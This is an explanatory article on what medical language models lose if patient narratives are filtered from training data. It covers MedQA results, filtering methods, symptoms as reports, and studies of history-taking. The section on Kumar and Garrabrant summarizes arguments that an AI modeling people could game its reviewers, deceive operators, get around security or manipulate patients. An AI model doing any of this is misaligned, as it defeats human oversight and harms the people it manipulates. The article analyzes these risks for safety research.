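# What medical AI loses when patient narratives are removed from its training data

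## Patient stories in medical exam questions, and the proposal to train AI without them

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn medicine largely from text. Some of that text describes particular patients, including what hurt, what worried them, and what they did about it. Researchers also test the models on such accounts, often with questions from medical licensing exams. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building scientific AI that knows as little as possible about human minds. For a medical system, that would mean removing much of this material from the training data, and it is unclear how much medical ability the system would lose as a result.

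Exam writers call a short written patient case a vignette. This one is invented, but it follows the usual American pattern:

> A 38-year-old woman comes to the clinic because her heart has been racing for three weeks. She sleeps badly and has lost 4 kg. She is sure that stress at work is the cause, and she has put off the visit twice. She tells the doctor that she takes no medicines, then mentions some capsules that a friend gave her to lose weight. Her pulse is 112 per minute and her outstretched hands tremble. Her thyroid gland feels normal. Thyroid-stimulating hormone is low, free thyroxine is high, and a scan shows that the gland takes up very little iodine. Which of the following is the most likely cause?
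>
> (A) Graves disease (B) Painless thyroiditis (C) Thyroid hormone in the capsules (D) A toxic thyroid nodule

The first half is patient narrative, the part of a case that comes from the patient or describes her as a person. It contains symptoms, which she feels and reports (the racing heart, the bad sleep), along with a belief about the cause and some behavior. It also contains history, which a clinician learns by asking. The second half contains signs, which another person can observe or measure, and test results.

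The answer is C. The scan rules out Graves disease and a toxic nodule, because in both the gland takes up extra iodine to overproduce hormone. Painless thyroiditis and swallowed hormone both fit every measurement in the case, and only the remark about the capsules distinguishes them. A blood test for thyroglobulin, a protein the gland releases, would distinguish them just as well, because the level is usually high in thyroiditis and low when the hormone comes from a capsule. So the woman's story is decisive only because the case omits that test.

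The woman says she takes no medicines, presumably because she doesn't think of a friend's diet capsules as medicine, and a doctor who guesses this will ask again. That guess is a small example of human modeling, the ability to represent and predict what people believe, want, feel and do. Reading a hormone level requires no human modeling, and interpreting a plain complaint such as a racing heart requires it only if one counts a symptom as a report about the mind.

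### MedQA and the scores of current models

MedQA is the usual test of whether a model can handle such questions. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled it from real and mock exams available free online, with separate parts for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part, which is what most researchers mean by "MedQA", has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The team set aside 1,273 for testing and left the rest for training and tuning models.

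Each question has four options because the team randomly deleted one wrong option from the original list. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so guessing earns about 25%. The reasoning behind an answer does not affect the score.

Patient cases made up 98 of a random sample of 100 US questions, compared with 25 for mainland China and 31 for Taiwan, where most questions ask for a single fact. The narrative details serve different purposes in different cases. In one example from the MedQA paper, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination. He reports that he and his girlfriend always use condoms, but when the doctor asks about travel, he admits to unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. The answer is chlamydia. Jin and colleagues explain it using the urine tests and don't mention the trip. The trip still helps identify chlamydia, because tuberculosis, another of the options,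 can also leave white cells in the urine while an ordinary culture stays negative. In another question, a man with blisters remembers swallowing one of his wife's blood thinner pills by mistake, which appears to be a decoy.

In 2020 the best model got 36.7% of the US test questions right, barely ahead of a program that looked up keywords in textbooks (36.1%). GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023. The scores for 2026 come from three tests with different questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on the full test set in September. The leaderboard on Vals AI's *MedQA* page uses 2,000 random questions from the collection. OpenEvidence, a company whose AI answers doctors' clinical questions, tested its new model, Darwin, against three rivals. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported the result on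 September 8, and TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* lists the rivals' scores.

| Test | Questions | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026 | 1,273 (the standard test set) | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, both 94.7% |
| Vals AI, last updated April 2026 | 2,000 | o1 96.5%, GPT 5.1 96.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4% |
| OpenEvidence, via TechTarget, September 2026 | 660 | Darwin 100%, Claude Fable 5 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% |

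A gap of a few points between rows means little because the questions differ. The comparison with people is clearer. Nananukul and Kejriwal use 87% as the human expert score and 60% as the passing mark. All fourteen of their models passed, and the lowest score was 67.5%, from a small 2024 model. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because almost all of them score above 95%.

Models still have some room to improve on harder tests. Darwin gets 72.8% on MedXpertQA, another medical benchmark, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave 34 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which solved 28. On average, only 31% of the journal's readers had voted for the right diagnosis.

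The best models score so close to the maximum on MedQA that it is nearly useless for ranking them. High scores are less of a problem for studying what a model relies on, because a score that starts at 95% has plenty of room to fall. The bigger complication is that a model can reach the right answer in several ways. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options and asked for a free-text answer, average accuracy across twelve models and three exam sets, including MedQA, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They also showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the hidden question. The strongest models managed this for about a quarter of the questions. They may have inferred some of these from distinctive options, but they probably remembered others, since the questions have been online for years. Memory doesn't account for most of the score, because for every model the largest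 group of questions was the one it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. But because of memory, a model may sometimes answer a familiar question correctly even with half the case removed.

Some of the questions are also flawed. For *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, a practicing physician reviewed samples and found MedQA questions that can't be answered as written, including one that depends on a missing electrocardiogram. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a more systematic check. Raters first answered each question and noted any missing information, then saw the official answer and could disagree with it. To get a perfect score on a set that includes such questions, a model would need to guess some answers correctly or have memorized them.

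### How a model learns from text, and what filtering removes

A language model gets most of its general knowledge in pretraining. Developers give the model a stretch of text from a very large collection, and the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). They then adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the word that actually follows would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 1 in 2 and about 4.6 if it was 1 in 100. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of words, which lowers the average penalty. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to reason at length, but they build on what it learned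 in pretraining.

A language model learns whatever reduces its prediction error, including facts about people, without explicit instruction. Predicting well what follows "She stopped taking the tablets because she was afraid that" depends on what patients fear about tablets, while predicting well what follows "Serum sodium 128, serum osmolality" depends on physiology. A case report contains both kinds of sentence, often in the same paragraph.

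Training-data filtering means removing chosen text before a model is trained. Developers usually write rules or train a small classifier to score each document for unwanted content, then drop documents that score above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted text, but also more of the text that should stay. Researchers use "forget domain" for the knowledge the filter should remove and "retain domain" for the knowledge it should leave intact. Here the forget domain is human minds and the retain domain is clinical medicine.

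Filtering is easiest when the two domains are in separate documents, but patient cases mix them. If developers remove the whole report of the woman with the capsules, they also lose the hormone levels and the iodine scan. If they remove only the sentences about her, they keep the measurements but lose the link between a low iodine uptake and a friend's diet capsules, which was the medically interesting part.

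Textbooks are a possible source of medical knowledge for an AI trained without patient stories. Jin and colleagues collected 18 of them and asked two physicians to check a sample of 100 US questions, and the books contained enough evidence to answer 88. But the books come to only 12.7 million tokens, and the team decided against pretraining on them because pretraining normally takes billions. The books also contain patient stories. One passage that the team's search program retrieved was a vignette about a 67-year-old former smoker with weight loss and a sore shoulder.

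### The argument for AI that knows little about people

Kumar and Garrabrant, AI safety researchers then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for attempting this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were writing about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can, and did not discuss medicine.

Much of Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is about checking a system's work. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up city data, and the plans look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. How much this should reassure the developers depends on what the AI knows about human judgment. If it has no model of human judgment, the plans probably look good because they are good. If it has a detailed model, it may have found plans that suit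 the reviewers better than the city. Kumar and Garrabrant call this problem a loss of independent audits and compare the AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exams instead of the subject.

They admit that keeping a system ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem entirely. If designers keep rejecting versions whose flaws they notice, they will end up selecting for flaws they don't notice. But that selection happens only a few times, between versions, while a system with a model of its reviewers can constantly optimize against them.

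The rest of the argument is about what happens when something goes wrong. A system that tries to deceive its operators or get around their security will do better with a good model of the mistakes people make. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A programming error could also flip the sign of a system's goal, and they would rather this happened to a system whose goal is solving puzzles than to one whose goal refers to what people want. They also raise more speculative worries, such as a model of a person so detailed that it can suffer.

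The concern about manipulation applies to patient narratives more strongly than the concern about independent audits. Doctors and engineers audit medical AI, so removing patients' stories makes an audit more independent only to the extent that knowledge about patients carries over to people in general. A model trained on every medical journal will still learn a fair amount about what persuades doctors. But case histories describe what patients fear, hide and put off, which is useful to anyone who wants to influence them.

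Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system with no model of people is hard to use, because it can't work out what someone meant and so needs the task specified completely. They add that some tasks carry information about people however they are stated. Their example is the transit system, which people will ride. Diagnosis surely carries more. Modeling people may also be the best way to do many tasks well. They conclude that designers should decide early whether to model people, and then do it either very well or not at all. Filtering training data makes this difficult, since in practice it removes some of the text about people and misses some.

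Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with Garrabrant in a conversation published in August 2021. His main objection was that keeping AI ignorant of people rules out much of the oversight in which people inspect how a system reaches its conclusions and correct bad reasoning. A system supervised this way is likely to learn about its supervisors, because that helps it satisfy them. The lost supervision might have done more for safety than the ignorance does. Shah also thought that very few plausible routes to a good outcome involve AI with hardly any human modeling, so work on such systems helps only if one of those routes is open. Garrabrant answered that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, that both deserve some effort, and that far fewer people were working on manipulation.

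They agreed more about which jobs to give to AI. Shah agreed that it is worth steering AI toward physics and engineering, which need little human modeling, and away from sales and marketing, which need a lot. Medicine includes both kinds of work, since reading an electrocardiogram needs relatively little human modeling and getting a frightened patient to mention the capsules needs much more. Shah's point about oversight is also somewhat persuasive for hospitals. Doctors will want to question a diagnostic system, and it needs some idea of what they are trying to find out to give a useful reply.

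### Three ways to take the story out

"Removing the patient's story" can mean deleting it from the question, deleting it from the training data, or rewriting it as a list of findings. People easily confuse these, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Question ablation means deleting one kind of information from a test question and measuring the drop in accuracy. Deleting the patient's story from the thyroid case would leave a vignette that starts at "Her pulse is 112 per minute". The model is unchanged and has still learned from every patient narrative in its training data, so the drop measures how much the missing sentences contributed to the answer. In this case they contributed a lot, and even an expert doctor would do no better without them, because the remaining text doesn't distinguish painless thyroiditis from swallowed thyroid hormone.

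Models rarely decline to answer a question, even when a careful reader would. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used a variant of MedQA with 1,373 questions, of which 162 had "I don't know or cannot answer" as the correct choice. GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% of them. Its overall score was 82.7%, which implies that those 162 questions account for about 148 of its 237 errors. After an ablation, a model will also mostly guess rather than decline, and some of its guesses will be right, so the fall in accuracy can understate how much information was lost.

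Filtering the training data changes the model while leaving the exam question intact. The woman still mentions her capsules, but the model has been trained on few patients' words, or none. The issue is then whether the model can interpret what she says.

Rewriting keeps the medical facts and drops the telling:

> Female, 38. Palpitations for 3 weeks, insomnia, weight loss of 4 kg. Taking unlabeled weight-loss capsules. Pulse 112, hand tremor, thyroid normal to touch. TSH low, free T4 high, iodine uptake low.

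The question can still be answered without the stress at work and the postponed visits. But someone had to get the woman to mention the capsules and then decide that they belonged on the list, so whoever took the notes did the human modeling instead of the AI. In 2020, Jin and colleagues automated a crude version of this rewriting by running questions through a program that keeps only medical terms before searching their textbooks. Developers could also rewrite the training text this way, which would be less drastic than deleting it.

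Ablation and filtering can easily produce different results. A model might lose almost no accuracy when researchers delete the narrative from its questions, because the test results are enough, yet have learned what those results mean from thousands of case reports that a filter would have removed. Or accuracy might fall sharply without the sentence about the capsules, even though a model trained only on pharmacology and physiology could use that sentence, since the only fact it needs is that some diet capsules contain thyroid hormone.

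Most of the evidence concerns ablation, because it requires only an existing model and a set of edited questions. Testing filtering directly requires pretraining at least two models, one with the patient narratives and one without. The proposal to build AI that knows little about people concerns training data, so ablation results bear on it indirectly. They show how often a diagnosis depends on something only the patient could have supplied, and therefore how often a filtered model would have to understand a kind of text it had never seen.

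## Symptoms as reports of what a patient feels and believes

Developers who want a medical AI to model physiology but not minds must decide how to handle the word "pain". It appears throughout the text the system would learn from, and it would also appear in the system's inputs, because most people see a doctor when something hurts or worries them. A statement like "my chest hurts" can stay if it is a fact about the body, like a pulse, but if it is a fact about the patient's mind, a "physiology-only" system that accepts it is already doing a little human modeling.

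### What pain is, and how anyone can tell

Pain specialists define pain as an experience. The definition that the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) adopted in 2020 describes it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with "actual or potential tissue damage", or one that resembles such an experience (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). The resemblance clause covers people who are in pain although nobody can find an injury. In its notes to the definition, the IASP distinguishes pain from nociception, the activity that a harmful stimulus sets off in the nervous system, and warns against inferring pain from nerve activity alone. In its notes to the 1979 definition, it had more bluntly called pain "always a psychological state".

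By this definition pain is a symptom, like feeling feverish, whereas a temperature of 39.2°C is a sign. But some signs also depend on what the patient feels. When a doctor presses on a sore belly and the patient winces, the doctor records "tenderness" as an examination finding. According to the IASP notes, speech is only one of several behaviors that express pain, so the wince is also a report of pain, made without words.

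The task force also consulted the philosopher Peter Singer, who objected, with two colleagues, that the 1979 definition confused what pain is with how to tell whether someone is in pain. They wanted to define pain as a kind of conscious experience and list the evidence for it separately, including what people say, what they do, and what happens in their bodies. Much of the disagreement about whether medical AI needs to model minds comes from the same confusion.

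### Two views of a complaint

On one view, a patient who reports "chest pain" is describing a mental state, so a system needs some model of a mind to use the report. That model has to represent people as having feelings, describing them more or less well, and sometimes not mentioning them.

On the other view, the complaint is an indicator of disease. People with certain diseases use the words "chest pain" more often than other people do, and a system can use that pattern without understanding what pain is. It would treat the words like a blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

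The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of evidence. A report changes the odds of a disease by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | disease) / P(report | no disease)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of emergency room patients with a heart attack report chest pain, and 20% of the other patients there do. A report of chest pain then multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 4. If 10% of all the patients are having a heart attack, the report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to about 31%. A positive blood test with the same two percentages would raise the probability by the same amount.

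Under Singer's distinction, both views can be partly right. Pain can be a mental state while the report of it works as an indicator, much as a doctor can use a thermometer without knowing how it works. But P(report | disease) depends on both how often the disease causes the feeling and how often people with the feeling mention it. An indicator system learns only the combined probability, which works as long as the new patient is about as likely to mention the feeling as the patients in the data were.

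### When the report and the disease come apart

Exaggeration changes the second step. Suppose 80% of patients who need a doctor's letter for an insurance claim report chest pain, whether or not they are ill. The likelihood ratio for these patients is then 1, so the complaint gives no information about whether they are ill. An indicator system can account for this if its data record who had a claim pending, because it can then learn a separate ratio for those patients. A doctor doesn't need such data, because doctors know what people do for money and can use that knowledge even when no dataset has recorded the motive.

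In the reverse case, a patient denies a symptom. With the original numbers, a report of no chest pain has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which cuts the probability of a heart attack from 10% to about 3%. Suppose the patients are airline pilots who could lose their licenses, and half of those who would normally mention the pain hide it. The share who report no pain then rises from 20% to 60% among pilots with a heart attack and from 80% to 90% among the others. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.6/0.9, so the probability falls only to about 7%. Patients also leave symptoms out for more ordinary reasons. *What Is New in the Rome V Criteria* (Tack, 2026) describes abelchia, the inability to belch. Patients come in with bloating, chest discomfort or gurgling noises, and many don't mention that they can't belch until someone asks.

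Detecting missed medication requires less understanding of what the patient thinks. Suppose a man with high blood pressure says he takes his tablets, but his pressure stays high. A doctor who believes him may prescribe a stronger drug. Pharmacy refill dates or a blood test for the drug could show that he has stopped taking the tablets, without anyone considering his motives. But they won't show why he stopped, which the doctor needs to know to get him to start again.

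A relative's account may contradict the patient's. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, built 45 artificial vignettes around a common example of this problem, distinguishing Alzheimer-type decline from memory trouble caused by depression. Each cue had a weight, and the sum of the weights measured how strongly the evidence favored one diagnosis over the other. Relatives' reports of decline and a patient's poor awareness of the problem counted toward Alzheimer's, while a patient's distress about failing memory counted toward depression.

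A complaint about memory is evidence against Alzheimer's, the disease the patient probably fears. A doctor might explain this by what each kind of patient knows about their own mind, but Nazzal's scoring system only has to count the complaint against the diagnosis. This is about the best case for the indicator view, since what looks like a judgment about self-knowledge reduces to a weight. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano chose the right diagnosis in 93.5% of the trials that had one. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting cues, it was right in 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Those nine trials used only three vignettes, so they are weak evidence about what the model was missing.

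The hardest case for the indicator view is a symptom with no physical finding. Tack, president of the Rome Foundation, which sets the diagnostic criteria for irritable bowel syndrome, describes research in which patients with the syndrome and healthy volunteers were given poorly absorbed carbohydrates known as FODMAPs. Magnetic resonance imaging showed the same stretching and gas in both groups' bowels, but only the patients had symptoms. Tack attributes the difference to how patients perceive signals from the gut. An indicator is supposed to point to something else, but here the scans show no difference for the patients' reports to indicate. A system could still learn that people who report these symptoms often improve on a diet low in FODMAPs (80% to 85% do at Tack's center), but that improvement is also something patients report.

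The indicator view therefore still holds in most of these cases, but to handle the insurance claimants and the pilots, the system needs data on who has a reason to exaggerate or hide symptoms. Using such data is a narrow form of human modeling. How much that matters depends on why the developers wanted the system to be ignorant. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about deception and manipulation. Knowing what people conceal, and from whom, is more useful for these than knowing that a heart attack can feel like pressure on the chest, which helps little with either. Developers so have a good reason to treat plain complaints differently from beliefs, fears and motives when filtering text.

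### Labeling a case phrase by phrase

A filter that makes this distinction has to work on parts of a case. Here is another invented vignette:

> A 61-year-old man has felt weak and sick for eight days. He gets dizzy when he stands up. He has no headaches. He took prednisone, a steroid, for two years for joint pain, and stopped it suddenly ten days ago. He had read that steroids make bones crumble, and he was afraid of ending up in a wheelchair like his mother. He has lived alone since his divorce. His daughter says that he now sleeps through most of the day. His blood pressure is 92/58. His face is round, and the skin on his forearms is thin and bruised. Sodium is low and potassium is normal. Morning cortisol and ACTH are both low. Which of the following is the most likely cause?
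>
> (A) Autoimmune destruction of the adrenal glands (B) Sudden withdrawal of a steroid drug (C) A pituitary tumor (D) Tuberculosis of the adrenal glands

The answer is B. ACTH is the pituitary hormone that tells the adrenal glands to make cortisol. Damaged adrenal glands make too little cortisol, and the pituitary responds with more ACTH, so the low ACTH rules out A and D. Long treatment with prednisone suppresses the whole system, which needs time to recover when the drug stops. A pituitary tumor can cause the same hormone levels.

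Seven labels cover the content: sensation, belief or fear, behavior, social circumstance, time course, observed sign and test result. The lenient filter removes only beliefs and fears. The medium filter also removes behavior and social circumstances. The strict filter removes everything the patient or a relative said, and keeps age, sex, signs and test results.

| Phrase | Label | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
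|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, sick, dizzy on standing, no headaches | Sensation | kept | kept | cut |
| For eight days | Time course | kept | kept | cut |
| Took prednisone for two years, stopped suddenly ten days ago | Behavior | kept | cut | cut |
| Had read that steroids make bones crumble, feared a wheelchair | Belief or fear | cut | cut | cut |
| Has lived alone since his divorce | Social circumstance | kept | cut | cut |
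| Sleeps through most of the day (from his daughter) | Behavior | kept | cut | cut |
| Blood pressure 92/58, round face, thin bruised skin | Observed sign | kept | kept | kept |
| Sodium, potassium, cortisol, ACTH | Test result | kept | kept | kept |

The question is as easy after the lenient filter as it was before. But the treatment is to give him a steroid again, and if his doctor doesn't know about the wheelchair, he may be back in the emergency department a month later.

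The medium filter removes the mention of prednisone, the obvious clue, but an expert could probably still find the answer. A round face and thin, bruised skin are typical of long exposure to too much steroid. If a man has these signs but too little steroid in his blood, he has most likely just stopped taking it. The absence of headaches also counts slightly against a pituitary tumor.

The strict filter removes that last hint and little else of use, so the answer can still be worked out, unlike in the thyroid case, where the capsules left no visible trace. But exam questions supply the test results, which makes the strict filter look less harmful than it is. In a real clinic, someone would measure this man's cortisol because he said he was weak and dizzy, and without that complaint there would be no cortisol level to interpret.

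Developers could also apply the same labels to training text, but the effects would be different. A model trained on case reports that had gone through the medium filter would read about many patients with low cortisol but rarely learn that one of them had stopped taking a drug. It could still learn from a pharmacology textbook that suddenly withdrawing the drug causes adrenal insufficiency. It would have much more trouble learning that people stop taking steroids because of something they read.

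Assigning the labels is harder than the table suggests. "He stopped because he was afraid" describes both behavior and fear, and a filter that drops whole sentences can't separate them. The prednisone prescription would also be in pharmacy records. If the medium filter kept prescriptions, a good model would infer from the prednisone and the man's low blood pressure that he might have stopped taking it. The daughter's remark is like a sign because someone other than the patient observed what it describes, but it reached the doctor as history. Some of what patients feel remains even under the strict filter, which keeps tenderness, and in structured records, which can contain pain scores.

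Existing labels are too coarse for some of this filtering. *Performance of large language models in numerical vs. semantic medical knowledge* (2024) describes *EBMQA*, a collection of 105,222 medical questions, 30,152 of which are labeled "Symptoms and Signs". A classifier trained on that label could not keep the signs and drop the symptoms, which is the strict filter's purpose.

Keyword rules can also misread medical English. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an exam question about a man with ripping chest pain who "reports being monogamous" and "denies any history of intravenous drug use". In a medical note, "denies" usually means only that the doctor asked and the patient said no. A rule that treats the verb as a sign of concealment would flag a large share of case reports.

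### Conditions that consist mostly of reports

The strict filter removes the evidence needed to diagnose some conditions, and migraine is the clearest example. Neurotorium's *1.1 Migraine without aura* reproduces the full criteria from ICHD-3, the third edition of the International Classification of Headache Disorders. They require at least five attacks, each lasting 4 to 72 hours if untreated. The headache must have at least two of four features: it is on one side, it pulsates, it is moderate or severe, and routine activity makes it worse or is avoided. The patient must also have either nausea or vomiting, or sensitivity to both light and sound, and no other headache diagnosis can fit better. An onlooker could see the vomiting and might notice that the patient avoids the stairs, but everything else has to come from the patient. Tests help mainly by ruling out other causes.

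Depression is similar. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires at least five of them during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The others are changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, visible agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death. A scale can measure the change in weight, and a doctor can see the slowing and perhaps a tearful face, but these signs will usually fall short of five symptoms. A physiology-only system could look for an underactive thyroid in a depressed patient, but it could hardly diagnose the depression.

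Irritable bowel syndrome is one of the disorders of gut-brain interaction, which the Rome Foundation's *What is a DGBI?* describes as chronic or recurrent digestive symptoms "without structural disease to explain them". Tack counts 34 of these disorders in adults and 22 in children. For one of them, functional chest pain, the Rome Foundation's *ROME IV Diagnostic Criteria* (2016) requires pain or discomfort behind the breastbone and the absence of heartburn, trouble swallowing and several diseases of the esophagus that could explain it. Chest pain, which seemed so similar to a lab value, is therefore sometimes most of the diagnosis.

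The newest criteria, Rome V, came out in 2026 and rely even more on the patient's judgment. For everyday practice, they drop the thresholds for how often symptoms occur and how long they have lasted, so the symptoms only have to bother the patient. The research criteria for irritable bowel syndrome now accept "pain or discomfort", where the previous edition required pain. Tack explains that patients in Asia and in Hispanic countries are more likely to describe what they feel as discomfort. An indicator system trained only on patients who say "pain" would have missed some of them, and data from examining their bowels would not have helped to identify them.

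Changes in wording like this one affect who counts as having the condition. Kyle Staller and colleagues applied three editions of the criteria to the same survey answers from 1,275 people in a British registry who said they had irritable bowel syndrome. According to GI & Hepatology News' *Rome V criteria capture more people with IBS, but a milder group*, 78% met the Rome III criteria, 59% met Rome IV and 70% met Rome V. The Rome V figure is approximate because the researchers had to reconstruct those criteria from questionnaires written for the earlier editions. It fell to 47% when they applied Rome V's new exclusion for continuous pain more strictly.

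These conditions are still real. In a trial that Tack describes, doctors injected botulinum toxin into the upper esophageal sphincter of 25 patients with abelchia, and 88% responded, compared with 4% of the 25 who received a placebo. The toxin acts on a muscle, but the diagnosis requires patients to confirm that they can't belch. A system that ignored what patients say would therefore never recommend the treatment.

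Even the lenient filter removes information that can affect treatment. Tack compares two women in their forties who both have irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhea. One chooses carefully in restaurants and otherwise lives normally. The other sometimes stays home from work for days, and wakes at night in panic that her symptoms are starting again. Tack would consider a mild diet or a locally acting drug for the first woman, and perhaps a more complex diet, behavioral therapy or a drug that acts on the nerves for the second. The lenient filter removes the panic. The medium filter also removes the days at home, which makes the two women look the same.

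A model could learn the criteria for all these conditions from a manual, without reading about any patients. Developers would have to decide whether a criterion such as "feelings of worthlessness or guilt" is medical knowledge or knowledge about minds, and it is plainly both. If they keep the criteria, the model can match a well-organized description against them, but it may struggle with a patient who says "I'm just tired, and the kids would be fine without me."

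### How much of the licensing exam is about behavior

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), whose style MedQA follows, publishes the share of questions on each topic in *Step 1 Exam Content*, *Step 2 CK Exam Content* and *Step 3 Exam Content*. Step 1 covers basic science, Step 2 CK covers clinical knowledge, and Step 3 is the last exam before a doctor can practice unsupervised.

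| Exam | Behavioral health | Communication and social science |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 10–14%, together with the nervous system and senses | 6–9%, communication and interpersonal skills |
| Step 2 CK | 5–10% | 10–15%, mostly law, ethics, professionalism and patient safety |
| Step 3 | 4–6% | 7–9%, communication, ethics and patient safety |

The two columns add up to 15–25% of Step 2 CK and 11–15% of Step 3. Step 1 has no separate figure for behavioral health. USMLE also classifies questions by discipline, with 10–15% for behavioral sciences on Step 1 and 10–15% for psychiatry on Step 2 CK. These overlap with the shares in the table, so they can't be added to them.

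A model that lacks information about people could lose more than a quarter of its points, and not only on these questions, because related topics are classified elsewhere. In the detailed topic list from USMLE (2024), migraine and fibromyalgia are under the nervous system, irritable bowel syndrome is under the digestive system, and patients' adherence to treatment is under human development. A question about a man who stopped his prednisone would most likely count as endocrinology. Jin and colleagues found that nearly all the US questions in MedQA are patient cases, so the narrative is spread across every topic.

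The shares also include much that has little to do with understanding people. "Social sciences" covers insurance deductibles, hand washing, surgery on the wrong side of the body and the legal duty to report abuse, all of which a model could learn from rules and manuals. Behavioral health includes intoxication and withdrawal, which a doctor can partly recognize from pupils, pulse and a urine test. It also includes malingering, where the examinee must consider that the patient may be lying.

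MedQA doesn't seem to follow the official proportions. In a sample of 1,000 training questions in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), 55% belonged to Step 1 and 45% to Steps 2 and 3. At the current official shares, 6% to 12% of that mix would be on communication and social science alone. Yet *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists only one question on medical ethics, and three on psychiatry, in a random sample of 100 from MedQA. Yan and colleagues sorted 24,306 training questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, a similar collection, into 15 specialties, and 656 (2.7%) were psychiatry. Both counts give each question a single specialty, so a question about breaking bad news to a cancer patient could easily count as oncology.

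If 4% of MedQA is about psychiatry and ethics, a model that scored 95% on those questions and then fell to guessing would lose about three points overall. If the share were 25%, the top of the range for Step 2 CK, it would lose about 17. These figures assume that the model would forget everything about these topics and nothing about the others, and both assumptions are unlikely. The loss on the other questions depends on how often the patient's words decide the answer, which the topic shares don't measure.

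The exam also tests history-taking and physical examination much less than other clinical skills. Questions on them make up 5–9% of Step 3 and none of Step 2 CK. The typical vignette already includes the patient's answers, so a model can earn full marks for using the fact that the man stopped his prednisone without having to get him to admit it.

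## Studies of how much doctors learn from the patient's account

Medical students often hear that a doctor can make 80% of diagnoses from the history alone. If so, a diagnostic system that couldn't use patients' accounts would fail on most patients. Doctors have tested this claim by writing down a diagnosis at each stage of a visit and checking later how early they got it right. The share of diagnoses they credited to the history ranges from 41% to 88%, and much of the difference comes from which patients they studied and how they decided when the history deserved credit.

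### Where the 80% comes from

*A History of Patient History-Taking* (Zander, 2022) traces the idea to Robert Platt, who described 100 of his own patients in the *Lancet* in 1947. Platt wrote down a diagnosis for each patient after taking the history, again after the examination and again after any tests. His first diagnosis matched his last in 68 patients and was "substantially correct" in six more.

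The figure closest to the saying comes from *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975), a study of 80 new patients referred by general practitioners to a British outpatient clinic. After reading the referral letter and taking the history, the clinic doctor listed up to three possible diagnoses and divided ten points of confidence among them, then did the same after examining the patient. Two months later, the team compared these notes with the diagnosis in the patient's records. In 66 patients (82.5%), the doctor's diagnosis after the letter and history matched the one in the records. The examination supplied the diagnosis in seven more patients, and laboratory tests in the last seven.

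Those numbers account for all 80 patients, even though at least four still had no diagnosis after two months. The team seems to have counted these patients as diagnosed from the history because the doctors' opinion of them never changed. Without them the share is 62 of 76, or 82%, so including them hardly changes the result.

Hampton and colleagues excluded another 40 people who had come to the clinic with high blood pressure, because a general practitioner had already found the problem by measuring it. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so doctors can rarely detect it by asking questions. If those 40 count as diagnoses by examination, the share of diagnoses made from the history falls from 66 of 80 to 66 of 120, or 55%.

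Doctors elsewhere ran similar studies. Peterson and colleagues used Hampton's method in Salt Lake City in 1992. Roshan and Rao (2000), in *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations*, followed 100 patients in India and excluded two who never got a firm diagnosis. Sandler (1979), in *Costs of unnecessary tests*, assessed which part of the visit had decided the diagnosis. Wang, Asanad and colleagues (2018), in *Value of medical history in ophthalmology*, tested one senior neuro-ophthalmologist, a specialist in vision problems involving the nervous system. Leuppi, Dieterle and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnostic value of lung auscultation in an emergency room setting*, tested trainees on patients with chest symptoms.

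| Study | Patients | When the history got the credit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues | 80 outpatients, Britain | Right after referral letter and history | 82.5% |
| Sandler | 630 outpatients, Britain | History decided the diagnosis | 56% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 80 outpatients, United States | Right after history | 76% |
| Roshan and Rao | 98 patients with new or undiagnosed conditions, India | Right after history | 79% |
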